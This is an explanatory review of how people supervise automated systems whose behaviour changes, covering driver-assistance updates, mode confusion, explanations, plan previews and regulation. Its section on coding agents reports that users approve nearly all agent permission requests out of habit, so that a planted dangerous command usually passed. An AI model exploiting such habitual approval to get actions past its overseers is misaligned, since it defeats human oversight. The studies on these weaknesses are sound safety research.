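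In the University of Iowa dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Jimin Kim (2024) studied how well drivers understand assistance systems after an over-the-air update and how confident they are in that understanding. One system warned of collisions or intervened to prevent them, and another helped control the car.

Drivers who had tried the new collision system were more confident that they understood it, but they did not understand it better. Drivers who had tried the new system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

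This is probably because drivers can learn the rules of a system that helps control the car by watching it work, often many times on one trip. A collision system rarely acts, and a driver who sees it work once learns that it can work but not when it will fail. A demonstration drive after an update might therefore make owners of emergency systems overconfident.

Kim also studied how knowledge of a familiar system carries over to a new one. Features that stayed the same were associated with better understanding of the new one, while inconsistent information was associated with difficulty. This fits the findings on compatibility, though the results concern what drivers understood rather than how well they supervised.

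Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent two Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. During the project, a dealer twice updated the software at routine services, though the researchers had not requested it.

The dealer's paperwork confirmed the 2017 and 2018 updates but gave few details of what they changed. After the first, a researcher who knew the system took a test drive and noticed that the car now kept steering in places where it used to stop steering, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The second update gave the "hands on the wheel" warning a new picture, a change of colour from amber to red, and more urgent sounds. An ordinary owner would have had to discover these changes by driving, without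 the researcher's experience.

The updates divided the drivers into three groups. Cameras recorded how often they did something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating, while Pilot Assist was on:

| Group | Software | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 drivers | Before both updates | 5.7% of the time | 18.8% |
| B, 10 drivers | Between the updates | 7.4% | 24.7% |
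| C, 9 drivers | After both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The study cannot show that the second update made drivers careless, because the groups differed in other ways. Group C's training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. The researchers also recruited group C under a different rule about commuting, and its members drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. Reagan and colleagues think the updates probably influenced behaviour, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the updates' effect from that of the other factors.

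No driver in the study experienced an update partway through, so it provides no evidence on how people unlearn an old version. In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled within a month on unchanged software, which suggests that habits form quickly, although the increase was statistically significant only in group B.

### Whether users can learn as fast as the software changes

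Each update causes only a short period of confusion if drivers learn a system's rules faster than updates change them. Otherwise, drivers may never catch up. No study described here measured both rates in the same people, so the comparison that follows is an inference.

Drivers seem to need weeks or months to learn how a driver-assistance system behaves. The AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* found that drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control improved over four simulator sessions held about a week apart. Each session included five events chosen by the researchers, far more than most drivers would meet in a month. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) found that understanding improved somewhat over six months on real roads.

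The two Volvo updates were 13 months apart. In the five updates that Sheng and Lu mainly examined, language models were replaced after two to seven months. A car that receives its software over the air could change at either pace, or faster.

A simple calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose a particular rule changes once every *T* drives on average, and a situation that reveals the current rule arises once every *N* drives. Assume that the driver's belief is wrong after each change and becomes right the next time the revealing situation arises. If both kinds of event happen at random, the driver's belief is correct for a share of the time equal to

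*T* / (*T* + *N*).

For someone who makes ten drives a week, this gives:

| How often the revealing situation arises | Rule changes monthly | Rule changes every 3 months | Rule changes every 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drive in 5 | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| One drive in 50 | 46% | 72% | 92% |
| One drive in 500 | 8% | 21% | 53% |

The frequencies are invented, and the table probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because most updates leave most rules unchanged. A good explanation from the maker could also correct a driver's belief before the situation arises. On the other hand, drivers do not always learn from one event.

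The calculation suggests that makers can change common behaviour, such as how smoothly a car follows traffic, without confusing drivers for long. They should be much more reluctant to change limits that drivers rarely encounter, especially when the change leaves more to the driver. If Ford lowered the speed above which its cruise control ignores some stationary vehicles, owners who had learned the old limit might not discover the change until the car failed to brake.

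## What displays, explanations and plan previews do for supervisors

The maker could tell drivers about new limits so that they don't have to discover every one on the road. A planner can show its user which mode is active, why it chose an action, what it will do next or how its behaviour has changed. Each kind of information could prevent a different error, but only if users notice, understand and act on it, which they often did not do in trials.

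### Showing the present mode

A mode display could correct a user who is wrong about which mode is active. It could also remind users which tasks they still have to do in that mode.

Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, tested both uses for Level 2 cars. They collected dashboard displays from 20 car brands and drew 45 generic versions. These combined three ways of showing adaptive cruise control, five ways of showing lane keeping, and three options for a hands-on-wheel reminder: an icon of hands on a wheel with the text "Keep hands on steering wheel", the icon alone, or no reminder. In an online study, 1,080 drivers who had used both functions each looked at one still image and answered questions about who was controlling the speed, who was steering and whether they had to hold the wheel.

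The pictures of cruise control and lane keeping did not significantly change drivers' answers. Drivers disagreed widely about who was steering, whichever version they saw. About 16% thought the car was doing all the steering and more than 18% thought the driver was, although the researchers had explained at the start that the car assists.

The message about hands worked better. Without it, 82.5% of drivers knew they had to hold the wheel, compared with 87.8% with the icon and about 94% with the icon and text. The text also led more people to say that the driver was doing all the steering, which is inaccurate but fairly safe. All the drivers had read a few minutes earlier that they must keep their hands on the wheel, so ordinary owners might do worse without the message.

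A plain instruction therefore seems more useful to non-experts than a picture of what the system is doing. Many cars show this instruction only after the driver has let go of the wheel, but Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues recommend displaying it all the time. An online survey can't show whether drivers would still notice a permanent message after a month.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, examined whether a better display would prevent mistakes on the road. They appear to have analysed the Gothenburg drives described earlier, in which 16 people used Level 2 and a simulated Level 3. Each driver used one display on the way out and the other on the way back, in random order. The older display gave only the most relevant information for each mode. The newer one had clearer cues about what the car could do and what the driver was responsible for.

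The researchers counted 10 cases of mode confusion with the older display and 15 with the newer one. Inappropriate actions, such as trying to start Level 3 where it was not available, were about equally common with both (19 and 18). The newer display clearly did not solve the problem, but it was not necessarily worse, because the researchers had not set out to measure which display was better and eight drivers accounted for all 25 cases of mode confusion.

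Novakazi and colleagues traced 24 of the 25 cases to drivers who did not understand what the two systems were for. Some knew there were two modes but thought they had to supervise both. Drivers who tried to use Level 3 in the wrong places often relied on what they had read about other cars or on habits from driving their own.

A different display might do more if the system itself is also simplified, as in Eom and Lee's cruise control with fewer modes.

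### Giving the reason for an action

Explaining a planner's choice could correct a user's false belief about its rules, especially when the choice depends on something the user cannot see. For example, a shopkeeper whose delivery robot takes a crowded street after rain could learn from a message that the park is muddy. In two small trials, however, people given reasons did not form better mental models.

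In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied eight office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. A screen outside each manager's door showed an estimate, on a scale from red to green, of how willing the manager was to be interrupted. A program had learned to make this estimate from the sound in the office, activity on the manager's computer and the manager's own reports over three months. For half the workers, the screen also listed up to three inputs that had contributed most to the estimate, such as "talking detected".

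The researchers interviewed the workers repeatedly about how they thought the system worked. Over time, the workers dropped some of their wrong ideas about what it was sensing, but those who saw explanations did no better than the others. Workers who learned about a new input from the screen had usually forgotten it by the following week. They relied more on watching the system, which could also mislead them. One worker saw no change in the display after she talked with her manager and wrongly concluded that the system did not use sound.

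People's broader ideas about the system barely changed. One worker who saw the reasons believed throughout that the manager was setting the colour by hand. If the screen was red when the manager was free, the worker assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key. The listed inputs did not change this belief, because the worker took them as the manager's justification for the colour.

Tullio and colleagues had only eight participants, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The reasons they gave participants named the program's inputs but didn't show how the program combined them. They also stopped the program from learning during the study to make people's beliefs easier to check, so the workers had an easier task than someone supervising a planner that keeps learning.

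In *Usability Trade-offs for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2004), Paymans, Lindenberg and Neerincx tested explanations of a system whose behaviour changed with its surroundings. Seventeen students watched two half-hour videos on a mobile device, one in a mock living room and one at a bus stop. The device switched its sound, picture, subtitles, touch control and speech control on and off according to six factors, including noise, battery level and the need for discretion. One group had icons showing which features were on and could look up why a feature was off, while the other group had neither aid.

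Before and after the videos, the students took a test of their mental models. The test described ten situations, and for each one they chose which of five combinations of functions the device would use.

| Group | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 5.38 out of 10 | 3.50 |
| Without explanations | 4.67 | 4.22 |

The group with explanations understood better what the device was doing during the first video, but afterwards was worse at predicting what it would do. This may be because people who can look up why the sound is off have less need to learn when it will turn off. The result is only suggestive, because the groups were small, Paymans and colleagues reported no significance test for the fall, and the group that fell furthest had started higher.

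### Correcting only what the user has wrong

The door screens and the video device showed reasons without taking into account what each person already believed. In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation, which starts from the user's mistaken beliefs. It keeps the plan and looks for the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the plan make sense. Explicable planning instead changes the plan to suit the user's expectations.

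The planner and the user each have a model of the task. An explanation is a set of facts from the planner's model that, once added to the user's model, makes the planner's best plan the best under that model too. The program searches for the smallest such set.

Suppose the delivery robot is choosing a route with 30 pedestrians on the street and after a millimetre of rain. By the formulas given earlier, the street takes 13 minutes and the park takes 12, plus 2 for the rain. Roadworks add 2 minutes to the street, and a locked gate adds 2 minutes to the park. The shopkeeper knows how many pedestrians there are but doesn't know about the rain, the roadworks or the gate.

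| Facts the shopkeeper learns | Street | Park | Route the shopkeeper expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 12 min | Park |
| Rain | 13 min | 14 min | Street |
| Rain and roadworks | 15 min | 14 min | Park |
| Rain and gate | 13 min | 16 min | Street |
| All three | 15 min | 16 min | Street |

The robot takes the street, which is the faster route given all the facts. It can explain this by mentioning only the rain. But if the shopkeeper later sees the roadworks, the park looks faster again and the explanation no longer justifies the robot's choice. A more cautious version of the method searches for the smallest explanation that still holds whatever other true facts the shopkeeper learns. Here, that explanation mentions both the rain and the gate.

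The method assumes that the system has an accurate picture of the user's mental model. If the shopkeeper already knows about the rain but believes that the robot avoids any street with more than 20 people on it, a message about mud will not help. The robot could give enough facts to correct several possible beliefs, but its explanation would soon become long. Users also have to remember the right correction, and the office workers in Tullio and colleagues' study forgot most of the new inputs they had learned about within a week.

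### Showing the plan ahead

A plan preview shows users what the planner intends to do, so they don't have to predict it. If the household robot listed its eight actions before starting, the householder could see that it would unlock the back door first and lock it last. The preview prevents an error only if the householder reads the list and recognises the problem.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and a language-model agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking flights, so that the agent's plan was correct for three and flawed for the other three.

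They divided people into four groups. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone answered whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. These are the figures for the 63 people who could only watch:

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
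|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People's trust hardly varied from task to task, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

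The clearest case is the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it always left one out. People who trusted the credit-card plan were less mistaken than the researchers' scoring implies, because the agent usually got the right result despite the plan's flaw. In the trip task, the plan was sound but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request, so even a user who judged the plan correctly could not have predicted the failure from it.

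Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it made the plans slightly worse on average. Editing helped a little in the currency task, where 10–13% of people who could edit got the right result. But people also spoiled good plans in the alarm task, where being able to edit the plan lowered success from 95% to 75% among those who could not correct the agent's actions.

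Approving each action was more useful in the trip task, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who had not edited the plan, but most people still accepted an unsuitable itinerary. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not significant. Being involved also took more mental effort and made people less confident.

The agent used GPT-3.5. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, which would improve the results but not necessarily make supervisors better at spotting the mistakes that remain. A flaw in one plan out of a hundred might be even easier to miss than a flaw in every second plan.

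### How people supervise agents at work

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its AI agents. New users of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with about 750 sessions of experience, the figure was over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%.

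Anthropic interprets its figures to mean that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the experienced users' role resembles that of a driver supervising Level 2 automation. The figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start.

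People review an agent's steps poorly when they must approve each one, which is a good reason to stop requiring it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

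Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no files of their own to lose. But the decline over a session is what we would expect if people approve requests out of habit.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some presumably rejected a plan because they had changed their mind, so 39% is not the rate at which they caught errors. The difference still suggests that users read plans more carefully, and that a designer who can ask for only limited attention from users should direct it to the plan.

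Users also seem to have more to contribute at that stage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Novices at the task abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, so the categories are rough.

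Professional developers have supervision habits that a householder may lack. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, describes people who plan carefully, actively supervise their agents and give them only a few tasks at a time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which surveyed 203 users of coding agents, reports that developers wanted agents to be reliable, observable and limited in what they could do before giving them more autonomy. They also wanted to be able to reverse an agent's actions. A preview is less critical when the user can undo a bad action. Users can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot undo an insulin dose or a late turn of the steering wheel.

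### Pointing out what has changed

A notice of what has changed could prevent the error specific to adaptive planners, in which the supervisor still holds a belief that was true until the system learned something or received an update. The notice would have to describe the change in behaviour rather than the change in software. For example, a driver can act on "The car now stops steering sooner where lane markings are worn" but not on "improved lane detection".

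Model reconciliation may work well for explaining a car's software update to its owner. The maker knows exactly how the old version behaved, and can assume that an owner who had learned it perfectly expects the same behavior. A program could then pick out the changes that leave more for the driver to do. Owners who never understood the old version would need a fuller explanation.

When a planner learns separately from each user, any notice that its behaviour has changed has to come from its own records. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents that shows what the agent has learned from its user, how it learned it and under what conditions it will apply it. In interviews, users said they didn't watch the agent's full record as it worked. They started from a summary and looked up details when they had a particular question. They would probably check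 for changes in behaviour the same way, so users who didn't suspect a change wouldn't look for one. A notice would therefore have to appear without being requested, preferably just before the new behaviour matters.

There is much less evidence for showing people a list of changes than for mode displays or plan previews. The interviews provide design ideas, but they do not show whether people who see such a list predict the system's behavior better afterward.

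### Steering that drivers can feel

A car can also use the steering wheel to signal what it is doing, so the driver does not have to look at a screen. This could help a driver who would otherwise notice a wrong action too late.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of dividing steering between a driver and automation in a simulator. In shared steering, both apply force to the wheel all the time, so the driver feels how the automation is steering and continually corrects it. In traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel. The driver then has full control until about a second after easing off.

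Twenty-four drivers, aged 23 to 36, overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. The simulator held their speed at 50 km/h, so they could only steer. Each drove four times with each kind of control. On each of these drives, the automation failed by steering towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

Drivers reacted faster with shared steering, and their peak force was lower. They also kept a larger safety margin, measured as the minimum time to collision, which is how soon the two vehicles would have hit each other if they had stayed on course. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the driver and the automation worked against each other about as much in both conditions.

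The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but part of it may be due to how George and colleagues measured reactions. With shared steering, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the automation's, but with traded control they counted it only once the driver had taken over. The safety margin, which does not have this problem, was also better with shared steering, but by only about a third of a standard deviation.

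George and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their traded control lacked the warnings and takeover requests found in real cars. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive. The experiment cannot show whether people would still feel a wrong movement in time after the automation had steered well for months.

Shared steering might also help with mode confusion. In the lane-keeping example, the system went to Standby on a straight road and the driver found out only at the next bend. A driver used to feeling the car's force on the wheel might notice when it disappeared, but only if the force was strong enough to feel on a straight road. George and colleagues did not test such a case.

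### Trust without understanding

Critics object that explanations can make people trust a system more without helping them understand it. In Paymans and colleagues' study, students who received explanations trusted their device more but became worse at predicting it. The researchers call the difference in trust significant but report a value of 0.36, which would mean it was not significant unless the number is a misprint. Stronger support comes from work cited by He and colleagues, including research in which explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and a study in which convincing explanations from language models led people to accept wrong answers when checking facts.

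Feelings of control can be just as misleading. In the steering experiment, drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control. They also felt that the car understood them better when it resisted them less, although it only followed a fixed path and had no understanding of them.

Other explanations have helped. Tullio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors made fewer mistakes with a diagnostic program when it explained its diagnoses. The explanations may have helped because doctors can check them against what they know about medicine, but most car owners know little that would help them check a statement about the car's sensors.

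Designers should arguably judge explanations by whether they help users predict the system and intervene better, and treat questionnaires about trust or mode confusion as secondary. Paymans and colleagues raise the possibility that people can use some systems well enough without an accurate mental model. That is probably true of a video player, where a wrong guess does no harm, but a supervisor who wrongly predicts what an automated car will do may have to correct it at 70 mph.

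Success at a task doesn't show that people understand the result, so understanding has to be tested separately. In the experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people with coding agents finished their first task more accurately than people without them, but scored substantially lower on questions about the code. When they had to extend the code, they did not do much better than people without agents. Novices with agents produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People still preferred having the agent.

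A test of intervention has to count unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors. Among the people in He and colleagues' experiment who could not correct individual actions, editing raised success by 10 percentage points in the currency task and lowered it by 20 in the alarm task. If a share *q* of an agent's plans were like the currency plan and the rest like the alarm plan, editing would improve the results overall only if

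0.10*q* > 0.20(1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/3.

The loss from editing was smaller in the flight task, at 6 points, but even then more than a third of the plans would have to be flawed for editing to help overall. Few people would keep an agent that failed so often. With a more reliable agent, a preview that encourages users to change plans could do more harm than good unless it also helps them recognise which plans to leave alone.

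## Testing and regulating supervision of a planner that changes

To support a claim that ordinary people can safely supervise its automation on a motorway, a carmaker would have to show that people like its customers know which tasks the car leaves to them, can predict what it will do, and step in soon enough when it goes wrong without interfering too often when it is right. It would also have to state which software those people used, because the results of an experiment with drivers may not apply after the software changes, just as a proof about a fixed machine no longer applies once the machine changes.

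Such evidence can also go out of date while the software stays the same, as the rise in distraction among the Volvo drivers suggests. A test on someone's first day with a car is therefore a poor predictor of how well they will supervise it later.

### What each measure of mode confusion misses

Researchers have no standard way to measure mode awareness, according to *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. They use questionnaires, eye tracking, drivers' responses to staged failures, and questions about what the system is doing or will do next.

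TNO, a Dutch research institute, developed a questionnaire on whether drivers find a car's displays clear and unambiguous. In *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs*, Souman, Post and colleagues (2023) had 99 people rate displays of varying clarity using 15 statements, then kept the nine statements that best separated clear displays from unclear ones. In a second test, 23 people watched film clips of a car switching to or from automated driving, and their ratings again separated clear displays from unclear ones.

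The questionnaire measures how clear a display seems, but a display can seem clear and still leave a driver with a false belief. Souman and colleagues did not test how people would respond on the road, and they had no benchmark for what score is good enough. In *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025) have since used the questionnaire in a driving simulator with both experienced and inexperienced users.

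A more direct method is to stop a simulated drive and ask the driver which mode is active. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025), in *Who is driving*, tried this at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. They searched the manuals and owners' forums of two cars for likely causes of confusion and recreated them in virtual reality. A tester could also ask what the car will do next, as Sarter and Woods asked pilots. That is closer to what a supervisor needs to know. But the pause interrupts the drive, and the question prompts the driver to think about the mode, so someone who answers correctly might not have checked without being asked.

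Eye tracking shows where drivers look but not what they understand. In earlier research, some drivers watched a hazard and still relied on the car to handle it. Heart rate and skin response can reveal strain, but a driver who is wrong and confident may not feel any strain.

Staged failures come closest to testing what matters for safety, but they are weak evidence of what drivers believe about the automation. A driver may respond slowly because of tiredness or distraction, or quickly because they wrongly think the automation is off and are therefore paying full attention.

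*Raising Awareness for Confusion* gives the example of a driver who texts while using a Level 2 system. The driver may think the car is driving itself, or may know the rules and text anyway. Suppose 20 drivers in 100 are confused and 16 of them text, while 16 of the other 80 text knowingly. A researcher who counted everyone who texted as confused would be wrong about half of them and miss the four confused drivers who did not text.

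The paper therefore recommends combining measures. If a driver predicts the car's behaviour correctly but texts anyway, stricter monitoring may help. If the driver predicts it wrongly, a simpler system or plainer instructions seem more promising.

### TNO's road test of a BMW

The Dutch transport ministry is considering whether to check how cars interact with their drivers as part of type approval, in which an authority clears a vehicle model for sale. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) tried out a method for the ministry at TNO in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*. They adapted it from ISO 21448, an engineering standard on dangers that arise even when a system works as designed.

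They chose a BMW 740d, which offers modes from manual driving to Level 3, and drove it around Düsseldorf. They did not use TNO's questionnaire. Their procedure had four steps:

1. List the car's modes and their conditions from the owner's manual.
2. Draw the possible transitions between modes, and try them in the car where the manual is unclear.
3. For selected transitions, trace each signal between the car and the driver, and ask whether the receiver could miss it, fail to interpret it or misinterpret it.
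4. Turn the resulting doubts into a list of checks, and carry them out on the road.

The car's Level 3 mode, Personal Pilot, works in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. The manual lists more than 30 conditions for using it, including a dry road, phone reception, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves. Few drivers could keep track of them all, so most would have to rely on the car to tell them when the mode was about to end.

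The first problem involved the Level 2 modes. The manual said the car "automatically" offers hands-free driving when conditions allow, and the researchers took this to mean that the mode would start by itself. The dashboard showed that the mode was ready, but it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. The testers at first wondered why it would not activate. The car's message mentioned a comfortable hand position near the wheel but did not directly tell them to let go.

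A more serious problem occurred a few seconds after a driver started Personal Pilot. The traffic ahead sped up, and without warning the car prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened because he was touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect his grip. "I couldn't press the throttle," he said afterwards. The car responded once he held the wheel firmly.

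The BMW complied with a UN rule for Level 3 systems, under which the accelerator switches the automation off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. As in the Nagoya crash, a rule meant to prevent accidental disengagement made it harder to take control deliberately. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could have told the driver to grip the wheel when he pressed the pedal. Other drivers took over without this difficulty in traffic that did not require them to accelerate or brake.

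On another drive, the car showed a message that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver was watching the road and took over promptly when the takeover request came. The researchers worry that a distracted driver would have expected more time. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The study shows that a small team with a car and a manual can find confusing transitions that the manual does not reveal. The researchers did not test a sample of owners, so the study cannot show how many would be confused. They also did not calculate crash risk, and they acknowledge that their list of checks probably missed some triggers. Testers who know many cars may also fail to notice what would confuse a beginner.

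### A proposed test for a changing planner

A tester could combine these methods to find out whether people can still supervise a planner after it changes. The plan below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and it would need a trial before a regulator relied on it.

1. Recruit people who resemble the planner's buyers and have no training on it. Give them only the introduction that a buyer would get.
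2. Let them use the current version for several weeks, with simulator sessions for situations that seldom arise.
3. Measure a baseline. Pause simulated drives just before the planner acts, and ask what it will do, what the driver has to do and how sure the driver is. Then stage failures, mixed with situations that the planner handles correctly, and count both missed and unnecessary interventions.
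4. Give a randomly chosen half of the participants the update, along with the notice that the maker plans to send to owners. Leave the others on the old version.
5. Repeat the prediction and takeover tests with fresh examples, once immediately and again a few weeks later.

The test needs a group without the update because people may improve with practice. Suppose missed takeovers rise from 10% to 14% in the updated group but fall from 10% to 6% in the other. The update has then raised the rate by 8 percentage points compared with what it would have been, twice the 4-point rise in the updated group.

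The test should concentrate on situations where the new version leaves more to the driver. The maker could find many of these by running both versions on the same recorded drives, but a compatibility score would not identify them. The BMW test also suggests staging takeovers in different kinds of traffic, since the accelerator problem appeared only when the cars ahead pulled away.

A planner that learns continuously has no single update to test. Its maker could instead limit what it may learn, and test how participants respond when the planner switches from one end of the permitted range to the other. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the threshold would change from 50 to 70. If people cope with that jump, they can probably cope with smaller ones, though they may find a gradual drift harder to notice.

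The number of participants limits what a maker can conclude from a test. If *n* people face a staged failure and all of them respond in time, the true share of people who would not respond in time could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 people, that is 5%. To show that the share is below 1%, a maker would need about 300 people, all responding in time, and the result would apply only to the staged situation.

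The tests would need repeating whenever the planner's behaviour changed in a way that affected the user's job. They would also need repeating from time to time if the software stayed the same, perhaps with a sample of people who had owned the car for a year. Participants would still know they were being tested, so they would probably be more alert than on an ordinary drive.

### What current rules require

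*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), directly addresses mode confusion in Level 2 systems. It took effect on 22 September 2024 in countries that apply it. Carmakers must have strategies that ensure mode awareness and must design displays that do not cause confusion with the car's other systems. They must also provide free information about the system's modes and limits in language that non-technical people can understand.

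The approval authority reviews the maker's documents and tests selected situations on tracks and public roads. But according to the regulation's introduction, neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the information. The regulation also requires cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, though it states that this cannot directly detect a wandering mind. TNO's *Safe AV-human interaction* criticises current rules on this point because mental engagement matters just as much.

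A maker that modifies an approved system in an essential respect must notify the authority, which can extend the approval, require further tests or demand a new approval. The provisions on modifications do not specifically require a new test of drivers' understanding. A later supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), adds guidance on sharing information about incidents and remedies.

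Makers of these systems must also comply with UN Regulation No 156, on software updates. Before an over-the-air update, a maker must tell the "vehicle user" about any changes to the car's functions. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists further duties, such as saying which functions will be unavailable during installation and letting the user find out afterwards whether the update succeeded. However, the definition reproduced in Glama's *un r156* also counts a fleet manager's employee or an authorised technician as a vehicle user. A maker might therefore be able to comply without telling the driver about the change.

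The European Union's AI Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle laws, but it could cover an insulin algorithm. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much and stop them. As passed in 2024, the Act would apply this article to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028.

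Under the Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe any changes that the maker planned when the system was first assessed. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless it was one of those planned changes. The Act does not require anyone to retest users' understanding after each change. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to competent, trained people, but this duty does not cover private use, such as a patient using a pump at home.

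Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Whether users hear about a change depends largely on the plan. The FDA can require the plan to include the labelling that people need to use the device safely as it changes. Its guidance also recommends that makers explain how they will inform users. A plan could include a new test of users' understanding, but the law does not require such a test for every change.

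### The US safety board's recommendations

US regulators do not apply Regulation 171. After investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the government and Ford on 14 April 2026:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems on driver engagement, complacency, misuse, maximum speeds and integration with other safety technology |
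| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the maker automatically of crashes that it has to report |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record whether the automation was available, on or refusing to start, as well as alerts and faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and recognises when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of it |
| Ford | Make similar improvements to driver monitoring in new cars |
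| Ford | In new cars, require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and set tighter speed tolerances |

The speed tolerances matter because drivers could set the speed-limiting cruise control up to 20 mph above the limit (NTSB, 2026). A 0.2-second glance at the road could reset Ford's timer. UNECE's rules also let a car treat a glance that short as renewed attention, but they are stricter in requiring manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road.

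The board asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July, but it cannot force anyone to act. Its earlier requests had mixed results. In the same letters, it closed three 2017 recommendations on crash data as "unacceptable action" and two 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring as "acceptable action", and replaced them with the new ones.

None of the six calls for testing whether drivers understand a system, or for telling them when it changes. Better crash data would at least help investigators establish whether a driver could have been wrong about the mode. But the minimum list omits the software version, which investigators would need to work out whether the driver had learned the rules of an older version.

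### Whether to restrict updates

Carmakers have a good argument against testing every update on people first. Suppose an update would prevent two serious crashes a month across all the cars that receive it, and testing takes three months. The delay would then allow six serious crashes that the update would have prevented.

But an untested update may also cause crashes. Suppose this one would confuse drivers and cause one extra crash a month, and that three months of testing would let the maker fix the problem. Over a year, immediate release would prevent 24 crashes and cause 12, a net reduction of 12. Testing first would prevent 18 and cause none. Immediate release would be better only if the confusion caused fewer than six crashes a year. These numbers are invented, and a maker would rarely know the real ones in advance, which is a reason to do some testing.

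Unrestricted updates also shift work to users. The maker decides when to release an update, and every owner then has to read the notice, work out what it means for them and remember it while driving. UNECE suggests educating and reassessing drivers, and developing a common standard for displays and controls. A common standard would probably help people who move between cars, but drivers would still need to be told when an update changes their own car.

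A sensible compromise would depend on how an update affects the user's job. Makers could immediately release an update that fixes a fault without changing that job. If an update gives the planner more to do, they could release it and then check whether users have become less attentive. If an update gives the user more to do, they should normally test it with users before release.

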